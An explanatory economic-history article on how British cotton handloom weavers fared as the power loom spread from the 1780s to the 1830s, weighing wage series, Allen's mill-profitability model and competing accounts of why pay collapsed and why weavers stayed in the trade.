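# How handloom weavers responded to the power loom, and what their record says about the transition to broadly capable AI

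## Who were the handloom weavers, and how did the power loom come to compete with them?

Handloom weavers wove cloth on looms worked by hand and foot, usually at home. The economic historian Robert Allen (2016) estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that close to a quarter of a million people in Britain wove cotton this way around 1810 to 1820. Lancashire was the centre of the trade. In the mid-1820s, about 60,000 of the 150,000 people in the east of the county were weavers, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*.

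Handloom weavers competed for decades with the power loom, a factory machine driven by water or steam and tended by an operative. It replaced them slowly, and pay for hand weaving fell for years before most weavers left the trade. Wage series, censuses and parliamentary inquiries recorded much of what happened to them in the meantime, which makes them a useful case for judging how people will fare as AI becomes able to do most paid work.

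### Work and pay in a weaving household

Cloth consists of two sets of threads. The warp runs lengthwise and unwinds from a roller called the beam; the weft crosses it. A weaver raises some of the warp threads and lowers the rest, sends a shuttle carrying the weft through the gap, and beats the new thread up against the finished cloth. Each pass of the shuttle is a pick, so a loom's speed is measured in picks per minute. Weavers originally threw the shuttle from hand to hand. John Kay's fly-shuttle, invented in the 1730s, let them drive it across by jerking a handle, but cotton weavers made little use of it before 1760 (Chapman 1904, *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*). Weavers also had to dress the warp by stiffening its threads with flour paste. They did this on the loom, a short stretch at a time, and had to stop weaving each time.

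William Radcliffe grew up in a weaving household and later became a manufacturer. His memoir, *Origin of the New System of Manufacture* (1828), describes how such families divided the work in about 1770. The father wove and earned from eight shillings to ten shillings and sixpence a week (12 pence made a shilling, and 20 shillings a pound). Sons who wove beside him earned six to eight shillings each. Women and younger children cleaned the fibre, combed it straight and spun it on a hand-wheel for one to three shillings a week. It took six to eight of them to supply one weaver with yarn, so most workers in the trade were spinning. Many families combined this work with farming. Of the fifty or sixty farmers in Radcliffe's township, only six or seven paid their rent from the land alone.

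Weavers worked under several arrangements. Some bought their own yarn and sold the cloth at market. Journeymen worked on another weaver's loom for about two-thirds of the price, and a master weaver might keep four to six looms with apprentices. During the eighteenth century, the putting-out system became the usual arrangement. A merchant, whom the trade called a manufacturer, supplied yarn to weavers in their homes and paid them for the finished cloth. Chapman traces the change partly to the warping mill, a device for laying out the warp threads. It was too bulky for many cottages and too costly for a weaver who needed it only occasionally, so merchants took over the preparation of warps. Some manufacturers also gathered handlooms into sheds where they could supervise the work, but most weavers disliked fixed hours, and as late as 1841 a government commission found that the majority still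 worked for themselves at home.

The manufacturer paid a piece rate, a set sum for each finished length of cloth whatever time it took. Allen shows what this meant for a standard fabric called printer's cloth. A piece was 29 yards long and 28 inches wide and required 87,696 picks. A good weaver sent the shuttle across 100 times a minute but spent about 35 per cent of the working day setting up and mending broken threads, which leaves an effective speed of 65. Weavers commonly took Monday off as well as Sunday. Over a week of 47.5 hours, a good man working full time made about two pieces. His earnings then follow from an identity:

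weekly earnings = (price of the piece − cost of yarn − manufacturer's costs and income) × pieces per week

Allen puts the manufacturer's income in 1815 at little more than a penny per piece of cloth. This margin was so thin that when the price of cloth changed for reasons other than the price of yarn, most of the change was passed on to the weaver's pay.

### Cheap yarn and the golden age

Spinning moved into factories before weaving did. By the 1770s James Hargreaves's jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame were spinning yarn commercially, and Samuel Crompton's mule soon added yarn fine enough for muslin. Radcliffe recalled that weaving households put their hand-wheels into storage between 1770 and 1788. Families with access to the new machines earned three or four times what they had before, but he judged that families without them lost about as much as the others gained, and his township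 had to levy a substantial poor rate for the first time. The number of looms did not rise during this period.

The gains came afterwards, when there was plenty of yarn but too few people to weave it. Imports of raw cotton rose by nearly 320 per cent between 1781 and 1791. Families fitted up barns and cart-houses as loom-shops, then built new cottages with loom-shops attached. Radcliffe called the years from 1788 to 1803 the "golden age" of the trade and said that families brought home from 40 to 120 shillings a week, with watches for the men and silver or plated spoons on the table. These are family totals, often from several looms, and he was writing 25 years later. Other witnesses describe similar prosperity among weavers of the finest cloth. Chapman quotes an old inhabitant of Bolton who remembered weavers of cambric, a fine dress fabric, making 36 shillings a week, and a witness who told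 Parliament that muslin weavers of about 1793 wore top boots and ruffled shirts to deliver their cloth.

Allen calculates that the good years came later. He finds that weavers earned about as much as building labourers for most of the late 1780s and early 1790s. Their pay rose above the labourers' in the late 1790s and stayed higher for about twenty years, apart from a dip after war resumed in 1803. Radcliffe's neighbours may have moved early into the fabrics that paid best.

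Weavers of fustian, a heavy, coarse cloth, had no golden age in the 1790s. William Rowbottom of Oldham, whose diary Chapman quotes, recorded that some fustian manufacturers failed in 1788 and the survivors cut what they paid. In August 1793 he thought it "nearly an impossibility" for weavers to earn the necessities of life. Chapman suggests that fashion had moved to lighter goods, that weavers who failed at fine work fell back on coarse, and that almost anyone could learn coarse weaving quickly. The power loom played no part in this. A boom in the industry did not protect weavers whose work newcomers could learn so easily.

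### From Cartwright to a working machine

In the summer of 1784 Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who had never seen anyone weave, was talking with some Manchester men at Matlock. One of them predicted that once Arkwright's patent expired, the mills would spin so much cotton that no one could find enough hands to weave it. Cartwright replied that Arkwright should invent a weaving mill. The others thought this impossible, so he pointed to a chess-playing automaton then on show in London, which later proved to be a fraud. He patented a loom in 1785. By his own account, which Guest (1823) reprints in *The Steam Loom*, two powerful men could work the loom only slowly and for a short time.

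Cartwright then looked at how other people wove, improved the design and spent about £30,000 on it without making a profit. His own mill failed. Manchester manufacturers built a larger one under licence in about 1790, and it burnt down. Chapman doubts that the fire cost the owners much, since they were still spending heavily on experiments. A mill with 200 looms at Pollokshaws, near Glasgow, ran for years without a profit. Much of the trouble came from dressing the warp, which meant stopping the loom every few minutes to paste the next stretch of thread. Each loom therefore needed its own attendant and stood idle for much of the day.

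Two inventions of 1803, both from Stockport or nearby, changed this. A manufacturer named Horrocks, who had worked on power looms since 1795, patented a loom with a crank driving its parts. Thomas Johnson, a weaver and mechanic, devised a machine that dressed the whole warp before it went into the loom. Johnson worked for William Radcliffe, who remembered the handloom weavers fondly but helped to create the machine that overtook them. Because the warp was already dressed, the loom could keep running, and one worker with an assistant could mind two looms.

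Allen takes the later speeds of the power loom from the historian John Lyons's detailed reconstruction of the industry. These speeds account for stoppages and can be compared with the 65 picks a minute of a good hand weaver.

| Date | Stage of the power loom | Effective picks a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1803 | Horrocks's loom | 35 |
| By about 1820 | Horrocks's design as early users improved it | about 65 |
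| 1822 | Richard Roberts's patented improvements | about 76 |
| By 1836 | Looms following William Dickson's design of 1828 | about 100 |
| 1842 | Kenworthy and Bullough's improvements | about 130 |
| 1860 | Further improvements | 200 |

For its first fifteen years or so in commercial use, then, the power loom was slower than a person.

### How a slower loom could pay

Mill owners ran their power looms for 12 to 14 hours a day, while the hand weaver in Allen's calculation worked for nine and a half. At 35 picks a minute, a power loom made about 27,000 picks in a 13-hour day, compared with about 37,000 for the hand weaver in his shorter one. A worker minding two power looms made nearly 55,000, about half again as many as the hand weaver. That worker was usually a woman or a teenager and cost less than a skilled man earned at home.

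The advantage grew quickly as the looms sped up. By 1823, Guest reported, a fifteen-year-old with two power looms wove seven pieces of shirting in the time a very good hand weaver needed for two. This shirting took nearly the same number of picks as printer's cloth, so at the loom speeds of the early 1820s, weaving seven pieces on two looms would have taken roughly 70 to 80 hours a week, which agrees well with Allen's factory day. Guest also reported that a mill of 200 power looms employed 125 people, most of them under twenty, and made 700 pieces a week. He reckoned that cottagers would need 875 handlooms to match it, because many were children or women with a household to run, and few wove as fast as the best men.

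Manufacturers had reasons besides cost to adopt the power loom. Machine-made cloth was more even, and Chapman mentions dishonest dealers who stamped hand-woven cloth "power-loom" to sell it. Mills also delivered more reliably. According to William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, an employer of cottage weavers could not predict to within two or three weeks when a piece would come back, so a mill could win an order even when its cloth cost slightly more.

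### Did high earnings bring the machine into being?

Allen goes further, arguing that the golden age itself made the power loom worth developing. In his account, weavers' high earnings raised the value of the labour a machine could save, so inventors could put a crude, slow loom to commercial use and improve it while it earned money. If weavers had earned less, someone would have had to finance a much better machine before seeing any return.

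To test this he takes a mill of 100 looms with a ten-horsepower steam engine, which cost about £4,500 to build and equip. He finds the annual rate of return, r, that satisfies

K = Σ (pq − C) / (1 + r)^t, summed over years t = 1 to 10

where K is the cost of the mill, p the price of a piece, q the number of pieces made in a year and C the yearly running costs. Prices are averages for 1800–14. Output rises with the speed of the loom, while the wages of the people minding the looms stay the same, so a faster loom spreads those wages over more cloth. The link to the golden age runs through p. Hand weavers still made nearly all the cloth, and what they earned determined the price at which a mill could sell.

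Investors of the time expected a return of 10 to 15 per cent. With a dressing machine, and at weavers' actual earnings, the mill returns 10 per cent at 36 picks a minute and 15 per cent at 38, but loses 11 per cent a year at 30. Horrocks's loom ran at 35, and Allen counts its closeness to the speed needed for a 10 per cent return as evidence for the model. Without the dressing machine, the same loom does not even cover its running costs.

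Allen then supposes that there had been no golden age and weavers had gone on earning a building labourer's wage. The price of a piece falls from 279 pence to 249. Yarn cost about 189 pence, so the sum left for everything else drops by a third, from 90 pence to 60. The break-even speed rises to about 64 picks with a dressing machine and about 80 without one. By his dating, looms did not reach those speeds until 1822 and 1825. He doubts that anyone would have paid for two decades of improvement with no working mills to learn from, and concludes that the power loom "might never have happened" without the golden age.

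The calculation makes a good case that the 1803 loom would not have been profitable at a labourer's wage, but it is weaker support for the larger conclusion. The model covers the cost of running a mill but not of inventing a loom, so the claim that nobody would have financed a better loom is a judgement added to the arithmetic. The timing also fits poorly, since Cartwright spent his fortune in years when, on Allen's own series, weavers mostly earned no more than labourers, and Horrocks started before their pay had clearly pulled ahead. Cartwright was motivated by the prospect of more yarn than anyone could weave. Radcliffe campaigned against the export of British yarn and wanted British weaving to keep pace with British spinning. High earnings may better explain when the loom first became profitable than why people were working on it.

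The counterfactual also lowers the hand weaver's pay and leaves the mill worker's wage unchanged. Much of the saving came from the gap between the two. In a later exchange with Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider, Allen accepts that the power loom cut costs partly by replacing well-paid men with low-paid women. That exchange was mainly about spinning, where he makes a parallel argument. *Losing the thread* (Humphries and Schneider 2020) defends wage evidence that hand spinners were not well paid to begin with. This evidence does not apply to weavers, whose prosperous years are well documented, but it weakens the claim that high wages generally led to mechanisation. Allen's best outside support comes from Ulster, where linen weavers' wages were low and manufacturers did not adopt the power loom until wages rose in the 1850s.

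The golden-age premium in Allen's model is 30 pence a piece, or about five shillings a week for a weaver making two pieces. That is well short of the "double or triple" a labourer's pay that he mentions in his conclusion, which must describe the best years or the best cloths. On his figures, this fairly modest premium, averaged over fifteen years, was enough to make a machine half as fast as a person almost profitable.

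### The spread of power looms

Manufacturers were slow to adopt the power loom at first. Chapman gives 2,400 power looms at work in the United Kingdom in 1813, ten years after the patents of Horrocks and Johnson and near the end of the handloom weavers' best period. The number rose to 14,150 in 1820, 55,500 in 1829 and about 100,000 in 1833.

The slow start is hard to reconcile with the model, in which a loom much faster than 38 picks should have earned large profits at golden-age prices. Chapman explains that early power looms had problems that a speed rating does not capture. They kept running when a thread broke, the best workers avoided them, and those who took the work often did so sullenly. In 1819 the Manchester spinner John Kennedy still doubted whether the labour saved outweighed the cost of power and machinery and the disadvantage of having to keep a mill constantly at work.

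There were about 240,000 handlooms in 1820, and the total held steady or rose over the next ten years. The early mills took over plain, coarse cloth first. At Oldham, weavers began to feel the competition around 1818 to 1820, and a few years later Rowbottom wrote that factories were weaving everything a power loom could weave. At Bolton, which made finer goods, 7,000 to 8,000 people still wove by hand in 1834, while 733 worked 1,466 power looms. Muslin and other delicate work was only then starting to move into the mills. In 1845 the factory inspector Leonard Horner counted 138,720 power looms weaving cotton in his district alone and reported that the number of power looms there had more than doubled in ten years.

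## How far did piece rates fall, and was the machine the cause?

Cotton handloom weavers earned about 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830, according to a series that the statistician George Henry Wood compiled in 1910. Other records differ in detail, but most also show a total loss of well over half of weavers' pay. About 85 per cent of the fall between 1806 and 1830 in Wood's series had happened by 1820, when power looms in total could weave only about a tenth as much cloth as handlooms. The power loom is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the early fall, though it probably explains why pay did not recover.

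### What the records measure

A weaver's piece rate, weekly earnings and real earnings changed by different amounts. When the piece rate fell, weavers who worked longer hours saw their earnings fall by less than the rate. Earnings fell faster after loom costs were deducted, because a loom cost nearly as much to maintain in a bad year as in a good one. Real earnings also depended on the price of food and other necessities.

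The table compares the main records. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reprints Wood's figures for weekly earnings and the local figures for Colne and Oldham. The rest of the figures come from Chapman.

| Record | Kind of measure | Early figure | Around 1820 | 1830–34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood's series | Weekly earnings | 240d (1806) | 99d (1820) | 75d (1830) |
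| Near Colne, family of six | Weekly earnings before loom costs | 52s (1814) | 23s 4d (1820) | 12s (1833) |
| Near Oldham, 63 hours' work | Weekly earnings | 13s 9d (1814) | 9s (1820) | 4s 6d (1833) |
| One kind of cloth at Bolton | Piece rate | 29s (1797) | – | 5s 6d (1834) |
| Cambric, 24 yards | Piece rate | 31s 6d (1800) | 12s (1820) | – |
| Parliamentary committee of 1835 | Provisions a week's wage would buy | 281 lb (1797–1804) | 103 or 108 lb (1818–25) | 83 lb (1832–34) |

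Wood worked from contemporary statements of what weavers earned. Allen notes that compilers of such figures usually recorded the earnings of either a "good" worker or an "ordinary" one, so a change in the kind of worker could look like a change in pay. The starting figure also depends on evidence from a handful of places. *Working-class “Progress” in Lancashire*, a socialist article on Wood's book, quotes some of his evidence for 1806: 21 or 22 shillings at Bolton, 22 shillings at Wigton in Cumberland and 17s 8d at Glasgow. Wood thought such a large fall in the industry's average pay needed "very sound evidence".

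Allen's figures for printer's cloth give a rough check on Wood's 240 pence a week for 1806. At average prices for 1800–14, a piece sold for 90 pence more than its yarn cost. A good male weaver, making 2.1 pieces a week, could therefore have earned at most 190 pence, even if the manufacturer had taken nothing. Either 1806 was a better year than most, or Wood's figure describes weavers of finer cloth, which was Bolton's speciality. If earnings had started at 190 pence, they would have fallen by 48 per cent by 1820 instead of 59.

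The Colne figures show a steeper fall in income once fixed costs are deducted. Loom repairs, rent and similar expenses took 5s 3d a week from the family's earnings until 1825 and 4s 3d afterwards. Between 1814 and 1833 earnings before these costs fell by 77 per cent, while what remained for food, clothing and everything else fell by 83 per cent, to 7s 9d a week.

Piece rates at Bolton fell by 81 per cent between 1797 and 1834. This may understate the cut, since weavers often complained that manufacturers gave out longer warps but paid the same for the piece. Small improvements to the handloom offset some of the cut by letting weavers make more cloth in a day, but Chapman gives them little weight.

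### Wages in pounds of food

The 1835 House of Commons committee on weavers' petitions calculated how much food a weaver's wage would buy. It put the weekly wage for 1797–1804 at 26s 8d, enough for 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of butcher's meat. The average of the four is 281 pounds, which is what a weaver could buy by spending a quarter of the wage on each. Potatoes make up nearly three-quarters of that weight, so the average depends heavily on their price. By 1825–32 the wage had fallen by 62 per cent measured in flour, from 100 pounds to 38, and by 70 per cent measured by the four-food average. The money wage fell by 76 per cent over the same period, so cheaper food made up for some of the lost pay, but not much of it.

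The wages in this table appear to come from a single person. In Hansard's *Hand-loom weavers*, the record of the Commons debate on the committee's report, the Scottish member John Maxwell attributes them to "a very intelligent Hand-loom Weaver" who had testified. Maxwell told the House that the man's wage in 1797 had bought 281 pounds of flour "besides all the other necessaries of life". It would actually have bought 100 pounds of flour, with nothing left over.

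Modern price indexes give a similar result. Using Allen's index, Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real earnings more than halved between 1806 and 1820. On the same index, cotton factory workers' real earnings fell by about 10 per cent, although their money wage rose from 121 to 124 pence. Prices must therefore have risen by about 14 per cent, which puts the weavers' real loss at about 64 per cent. Acemoglu and Johnson also write that weavers' real earnings fell to about a quarter of their golden-age peak. That would require a peak of nearly 30 shillings a week, more than the committee's witness reported and far more than Allen calculates for the late 1780s.

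### Evidence from people asking for help

Much of this evidence reached Parliament because weavers were petitioning for a legal minimum wage, which gave them a reason to describe their pay at its worst. The historian Duncan Bythell makes this point in his study of the trade, and Acemoglu and Johnson repeat it. But others described the same distress. Hansard for March 1834 lists three petitions from Bolton: one with 10,000 signatures, one from the magistrates and clergy, and one from 45 manufacturers. Some of the manufacturers wanted Parliament to stop competitors from undercutting them, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little they paid.

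Some weavers earned much more than the lowest figures. Commissioners who investigated the trade in and after 1839, whom Chapman considers more critical than the earlier committee, found that weavers whose work took unusual skill, or both strength and skill, still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week. Those whose work needed neither strength nor skill suffered most. In the debate on Maxwell's bill, a member named Clay said that a weaver and his family could earn about 25 shillings, more than a farm labourer. That was twice the Colne figure for a family in 1833, so he may have been thinking of the better-paid branches. Some weavers also sold yarn that manufacturers had entrusted to them, which gave them income that no wage series includes. One manufacturer feared that many could not have lived otherwise.

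Even with generous allowance for these problems, the fall was very large. Chapman accepts the official finding that pay fell after 1815 to a half or a third of its 1815 level. He adds a fall of 30 to 50 per cent over the previous fifteen years and estimates the whole decline at 60 to 80 per cent. Other workers saw no comparable fall. Coal miners in Northumberland earned about the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800, and builders' helpers were paid more in the 1820s than in the 1800s. High taxes and bad harvests hurt these workers as well as weavers, so something particular to weaving must account for most of the difference.

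### How a small fall in the price of cloth cut earnings

In Allen's formula, a weaver's pay was the price of the cloth minus the cost of the yarn and the manufacturer's costs. Pay could therefore collapse even if the price of cloth did not.

A good weaver made 105.6 pieces of printer's cloth in a 50-week year, or about 2.1 a week. (Allen gives the output as 61.26 yards "per day", but his yearly total shows that he means per week.) If the price of a piece drops from 279 pence to 249 while yarn and the manufacturer's costs stay the same, the weaver loses 30 pence on each piece, or about 63 pence a week.

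The price of the cloth has fallen by only 11 per cent, but the weaver's pay has fallen by at least a third. In general,

percentage change in earnings = percentage change in cloth price × cloth price ÷ (cloth price − yarn − manufacturer's costs)

Yarn cost 189 of the 279 pence, which left at most 90 for the weaver. The last part of the formula is therefore at least 279 ÷ 90, or 3.1, and any costs or income for the manufacturer make it larger. Unless yarn also became cheaper, each 1 per cent fall in the price of cloth cut the weaver's pay by more than 3 per cent.

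This arithmetic applies whatever made the price fall. Allen writes that cheaper cloth drove down weavers' earnings, which is a natural reading once power looms were making much of the cloth. But while hand weavers still made nearly all of it, lower earnings could just as easily have made cloth cheaper. If weavers accepted 30 pence less for a piece, manufacturers competing for orders would soon have charged 30 pence less for the cloth. We therefore have to use the timing to tell which explanation is right.

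### How much could power looms weave?

A loom's weekly capacity is its effective speed multiplied by the hours it runs each week. The estimates below assume that power looms ran 13 hours a day, six days a week. They also assume that each hand weaver had one loom and worked at the rate Allen gives for a good man, 65 picks a minute for 47.5 hours a week. The power-loom speeds for 1813 and 1833 are rough interpolations between Allen's figures for other years. The numbers of hand weavers come from Wood.

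| | 1813 | 1820 | 1833 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms | 2,400 | 14,150 | 100,000 |
| Effective picks a minute | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Handlooms | 212,000 | 240,000 | 213,000 |
| Power-loom capacity as a share of handloom capacity | 1.4% | 10% | 107% |

The result for 1820 could be too low, because most cottagers wove less than Allen's good man. At Guest's ratio of 875 cottage handlooms to 200 power looms, the power looms of 1820 had about 26 per cent of the handlooms' capacity. The result could be too high, because many weavers worked much longer hours by then. If they wove for 84 hours a week, the figure falls to about 5 per cent in 1820 and 60 per cent in 1833. On any of these assumptions, power looms were a small part of the industry in 1820 and a large part by 1833.

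Pay had started to fall long before power looms were common. Chapman cites evidence given to a Commons committee in 1808 that weavers' average pay, apparently for a fixed quantity of work, fell from £5 in September 1802 to £2 5s in March 1808, a drop of 55 per cent. The country had at most a couple of thousand power looms at the time. Earnings near Colne and Oldham then fell by more than half between 1814 and 1817. The power looms of those years could not have displaced nearly enough hand weaving to explain either drop.

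Hand weavers of plain, coarse goods faced more competition from the early mills than the national figures suggest, but some of the steepest recorded falls in piece rates were in fine work. Schulze-Gaevernitz's *The Cotton Trade in England and on the Continent* notes that power looms did not yet weave the Bolton cloth in the committee's wage table. Pay for weaving it still fell by three-quarters. Displaced coarse weavers may later have moved into finer cloth and pushed down pay there, but the power loom had displaced few people before 1820.

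### Could a few machines have set the price?

A new method can affect prices without a large share of the market. If mills could have supplied any amount of cloth at a low cost, customers would have refused to pay hand weavers more, and a few thousand machines would have been enough to lower weavers' pay.

Allen's figures for the cost of a mill suggest that competition from the power loom could account for only part of the fall by 1820. By then power looms had roughly reached 64 picks a minute, the speed at which, in his model, a mill could compete with hand weavers earning a building labourer's wage. Builders' helpers in England earned 27 to 30 pence a day in the 1810s and 1820s, or 160 to 180 pence for six days, while Wood's weaver earned 99 pence a week in 1820. The machine was therefore good enough to end weavers' golden-age premium over labourers, but not obviously good enough to push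 their pay so far below labourers' pay. The comparison is loose, because Allen's figures describe one cloth and a strong worker while Wood's cover a mixture of cloths and workers, but it would take a large error to remove the gap.

Manufacturers could also use the machine as a threat. Maxwell told the Commons that whenever higher food prices forced wages up, manufacturers brought in machinery to avoid paying the higher rate. The threat of this could have prevented increases even where no one had installed a power loom. It is harder to see how it would have caused the cuts of 1802 to 1808, when power looms were only starting to become profitable. The number of weavers also kept growing, which would be surprising if families had widely expected the machine to take over the trade.

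### Too many weavers

Wood estimates that there were 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788, 184,000 in 1806 and 240,000 in 1820. Between 1806 and 1820, their number rose by 30 per cent while their earnings fell by 59 per cent. If machines had been taking their work, both pay and numbers should have fallen, as they did in the 1830s. Falling pay in a growing trade suggests that people were entering it faster than demand for hand-woven cloth was rising. The counts are rough, and Wood gives 240,000 for every year he lists from 1820 to 1831. But Bythell also accepts a peak between 200,000 and 250,000.

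Handloom weaving was easy to enter because a loom cost little and a newcomer could learn plain weaving quickly. John Bowring, who sat on the committee of 1835 and voted against its report, told the Commons that anyone able to throw a shuttle had "some resource against starvation." In the good years, so many farm labourers took up weaving that, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, farmers had to raise wages to find workers. Hand spinners also took it up after machines took over their work. When the good years ended, these people were still in the trade, and their children could weave too.

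Irish immigrants added to the number of handloom weavers in Britain. Williams's *Irish in the East Cheshire Silk Industry, 1851-1861* describes how the decline of Ireland's textile trades sent many handloom weavers to Britain. They were a considerable part of Manchester's paupers at the end of the Napoleonic wars, and more arrived in the manufacturing districts over the next twenty years. Irish competition was also severe in the cotton district of western Scotland. Contemporary accounts may be biased, since an official report of 1836 called the Irish a "less civilised population" and English witnesses had reasons to blame outsiders for low pay. None of these sources gives the number of Irish people who took up cotton weaving, so their effect on pay is unknown, though those who came after 1815 cannot have caused the earlier fall.

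Demobilisation is a similarly limited explanation. Peace in 1815 returned soldiers and sailors to civilian work just as earnings at Colne and Oldham were collapsing, and weaving was an obvious trade for a man with no other. The timing fits the fall in earnings from 1815 to 1817 well, but again no figures separate these men from other newcomers, and demobilisation cannot explain the losses before 1808.

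### Slumps and price-cutting

War and trade slumps set the timing of many cuts. *The Industrial Revolution* describes how the war reduced employment for weavers and how the conflict with the United States in 1812 threatened the supply of raw cotton. Peace did not bring relief, because German manufacturers bought British yarn and had it woven in Germany. Schulze-Gaevernitz gives great weight to these yarn exports. He argues that they put British weavers in competition with weavers on the Continent, who could work for less because food there was cheap. The exports probably did reduce demand for British weaving, but he does not estimate by how much.

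Weavers often blamed employers who undercut one another. *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands*, a German social history of England, quotes a witness who remembered that all respectable firms paid uniform prices until 1809, so a weaver could tell from the type of cloth what he was due. Then "small designing men" entered the business and tried to undersell their neighbours. From 1811 to 1814, a manufacturer named Johnson fought to bring wages down, against desperate resistance from the weavers. *The Industrial Revolution* also attributes the cuts chiefly to small masters and reports that many larger employers would have accepted a minimum wage.

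Allen's formula helps explain this complaint. Manufacturers kept so little, and paid such similar prices for yarn, that a small master who wanted to sell cloth for ten pence less had to take almost all of it from the weaver's pay. He could do so only because some weavers would accept the lower rate. Price-cutting was therefore how a surplus of weavers lowered pay, and it did so faster in a slump. It would have lowered pay much less in a trade that was short of workers.

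Contemporaries did not agree on a single cause. The committee of 1835 blamed machinery, wartime taxation, currency changes that made taxes weigh more heavily, yarn exports, and competition arising from low profits. Only 15 of the 25 members present supported its report. In 1827, the Select Committee on Emigration, in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry*, had pointed to the change from handlooms to power looms as an important source of distress in the manufacturing districts. It reported just after a boom in power-loom building and a severe slump, when the machine's effects were much easier to see than in 1808 or 1817.

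### Acemoglu and Johnson against Bythell

Acemoglu and Johnson treat the weavers as a case of automation reducing the demand for labour. They argue that the power loom created too few jobs to replace those it threatened, that no other industry was growing fast enough to absorb the weavers, and that workers could not vote or legally bargain collectively. They also link the collapse in pay during the 1810s to the growing use of power looms.

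That last step is the weakest, and their own figures are evidence against it. They count about 11,000 factory weavers in 1820, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers. They also quote the labour historian E. H. Hunt in support, but Hunt wrote that mechanisation forced wages down most decisively after 1820, when most of the fall in Wood's series had already happened.

*The Handloom Weavers* (Bythell, 2008; first published in 1969) gives a better account of the early years. Acemoglu and Johnson take much of their evidence from it, including that weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, that thousands of people crowded into it, and that the power loom came into much wider use only in the 1820s. On this evidence, the trade was overcrowded well before the power loom was a serious competitor.

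Automation still played a part in the early fall in piece rates, through spinning. Spinning machines created the boom that attracted newcomers to weaving, and they put hand spinners out of work, many of whom took up the loom. For a time the demand for weavers was so great that pay rose anyway. When demand began to grow more slowly, the newcomers and former spinners were still in the trade. Applied to spinning, Acemoglu and Johnson's general argument about automation holds up better than their account of the power loom in the 1810s.

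The power loom matters much more after 1820. Britain's annual imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s, and by 1833 power looms could weave about as much as all the handlooms together. Without power looms, manufacturers would have needed far more hand weaving. Cloth would have cost more and customers would have bought less, but hand weavers' pay would very likely have risen from its low point.

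In Oldham, a weaver earned 6s 6d for 63 hours in the slump of 1817, and two years later pay was back to 10 shillings. The slump of 1826 brought it down to 6s 6d again. By then mills had taken over much of Oldham's plain cloth, and pay recovered only to 7 shillings in 1828, then fell to 5 shillings in 1830.

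## Why did so many weavers stay and accept lower rates?

Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820 and still had between 200,000 and 250,000 in the early 1830s, when they earned less than a third of what they had in 1806. Most probably stayed mainly because employers offered grown men little other work and because poor families could not pay for a move, even one that would have left them better off. The weavers' love of independence, which historians have often given as the explanation, also mattered.

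### Counting the people who stayed

All the counts are rough. Wood put the number of weavers at 213,000 in 1833, while Acemoglu and Johnson report an estimate of 250,000 for 1834. According to Hansard, John Maxwell asked the Commons in May 1834 for an inquiry into the distress of 500,000 handloom weavers, but he was probably including weavers of wool, linen and silk. For Glasgow, Murray (1976), in *A Social History of the Scottish Handloom Weavers, 1790-1850*, cites James Cleland's counts of the handlooms working for the city's manufacturers, which were 32,000 in 1819 and 31,990 in 1831. Cleland may have carried part of the first count into the second, because the two are so close, but they agree with Wood's national total, which was flat in the 1820s.

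The number of weavers could stay flat even as some left and others replaced them. If a weaver worked for forty years, a trade of 240,000 needed about 6,000 recruits a year just to replace those who died or grew too old. Chapman describes the most alert weavers leaving for other occupations while people whom hardly anyone else would employ came in. Newcomers had no lifelong habit of weaving to keep them in the trade, so if they took it up at the rates of the 1820s, they probably had no better work available. Many established weavers may have been in the same position.

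### A rule for staying

A weaver who had another job in view could compare the two with a simple rule. Staying at the loom is worthwhile as long as

w_h + v ≥ w_f − c/T

where w_h is weekly earnings at the handloom, v is the weekly sum the weaver would give up in order to go on working at home, w_f is the weekly wage outside, c is the one-off cost of moving, and T is the number of weeks of working life left. Dividing c by T spreads the cost of the move over the weeks in which it pays off.

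In Wood's figures for 1820, a handloom weaver earned 99 pence a week and a cotton factory worker 124. Suppose a young weaver has forty years of work ahead, at 50 weeks a year, and an old weaver has two. The table gives the lowest value of v at which each would stay. The moving costs are invented, except for the £1, which is Chapman's figure for refitting a loom for linen.

| Cost of moving | Young weaver (2,000 weeks left) | Old weaver (100 weeks left) |
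|---|---|---|
| £1 | 24.9d a week | 22.6d a week |
| £5 | 24.4d a week | 13d a week |
| £10 | 23.8d a week | 1d a week |

The cost of moving hardly affects young weavers, who should leave unless they value working at home at about two shillings a week or more, a quarter of their earnings from the loom. It matters a great deal to old weavers. If moving costs £10, or about 24 weeks' earnings, the slightest preference for staying is enough to keep them at the loom.

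The weak point in this calculation is the factory wage of 124 pence, which is an average for all cotton factory workers, and many of those jobs were not open to men. A weaver who was unsure of finding work also had to discount that wage for the time he might be unemployed. Even if moving cost nothing and he had no attachment to home, a man with steady work at the loom would have gained from a factory wage of 124 pence only if he expected to be employed at least 80 per cent of the time.

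### Little work for grown men

Cotton factories employed 90,000 people in 1806 and 126,000 in 1820, according to Wood. They added about 2,600 jobs a year on average, or one for every ninety or so handloom weavers, and the weavers had to compete for these jobs with everyone else in the district. Over the same years the number of handloom weavers grew by 56,000.

Chapman found that the first people to tend power looms in both England and Scotland were nearly all women, assisted by children. In 1824 the only men the mills usually employed in power-loom weaving were the dressers, who ran the machines that stiffened the warp. Boys growing up in the trade began to get jobs at the power loom some years later.

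Allen's cost figures for a model mill give an idea of how many jobs this left for men. A mill of 100 power looms had four dressing machines and a staff of twelve besides the production workers: a bookkeeper, an engineer, three mechanics, a watchman, a man to make the paste, a sweeper and four warehousemen. If men held all of these jobs and one man ran each dressing machine, the mill employed sixteen men, plus a few overseers. The 14,150 power looms of 1820 would then have provided between 2,000 and 3,000 jobs for men, about one for every hundred handloom weavers. The best jobs required skills that weavers did not have. Among the others, a sweeper earned 87 pence a week in 1818 and a warehouseman 114, little more than a handloom weaver earned.

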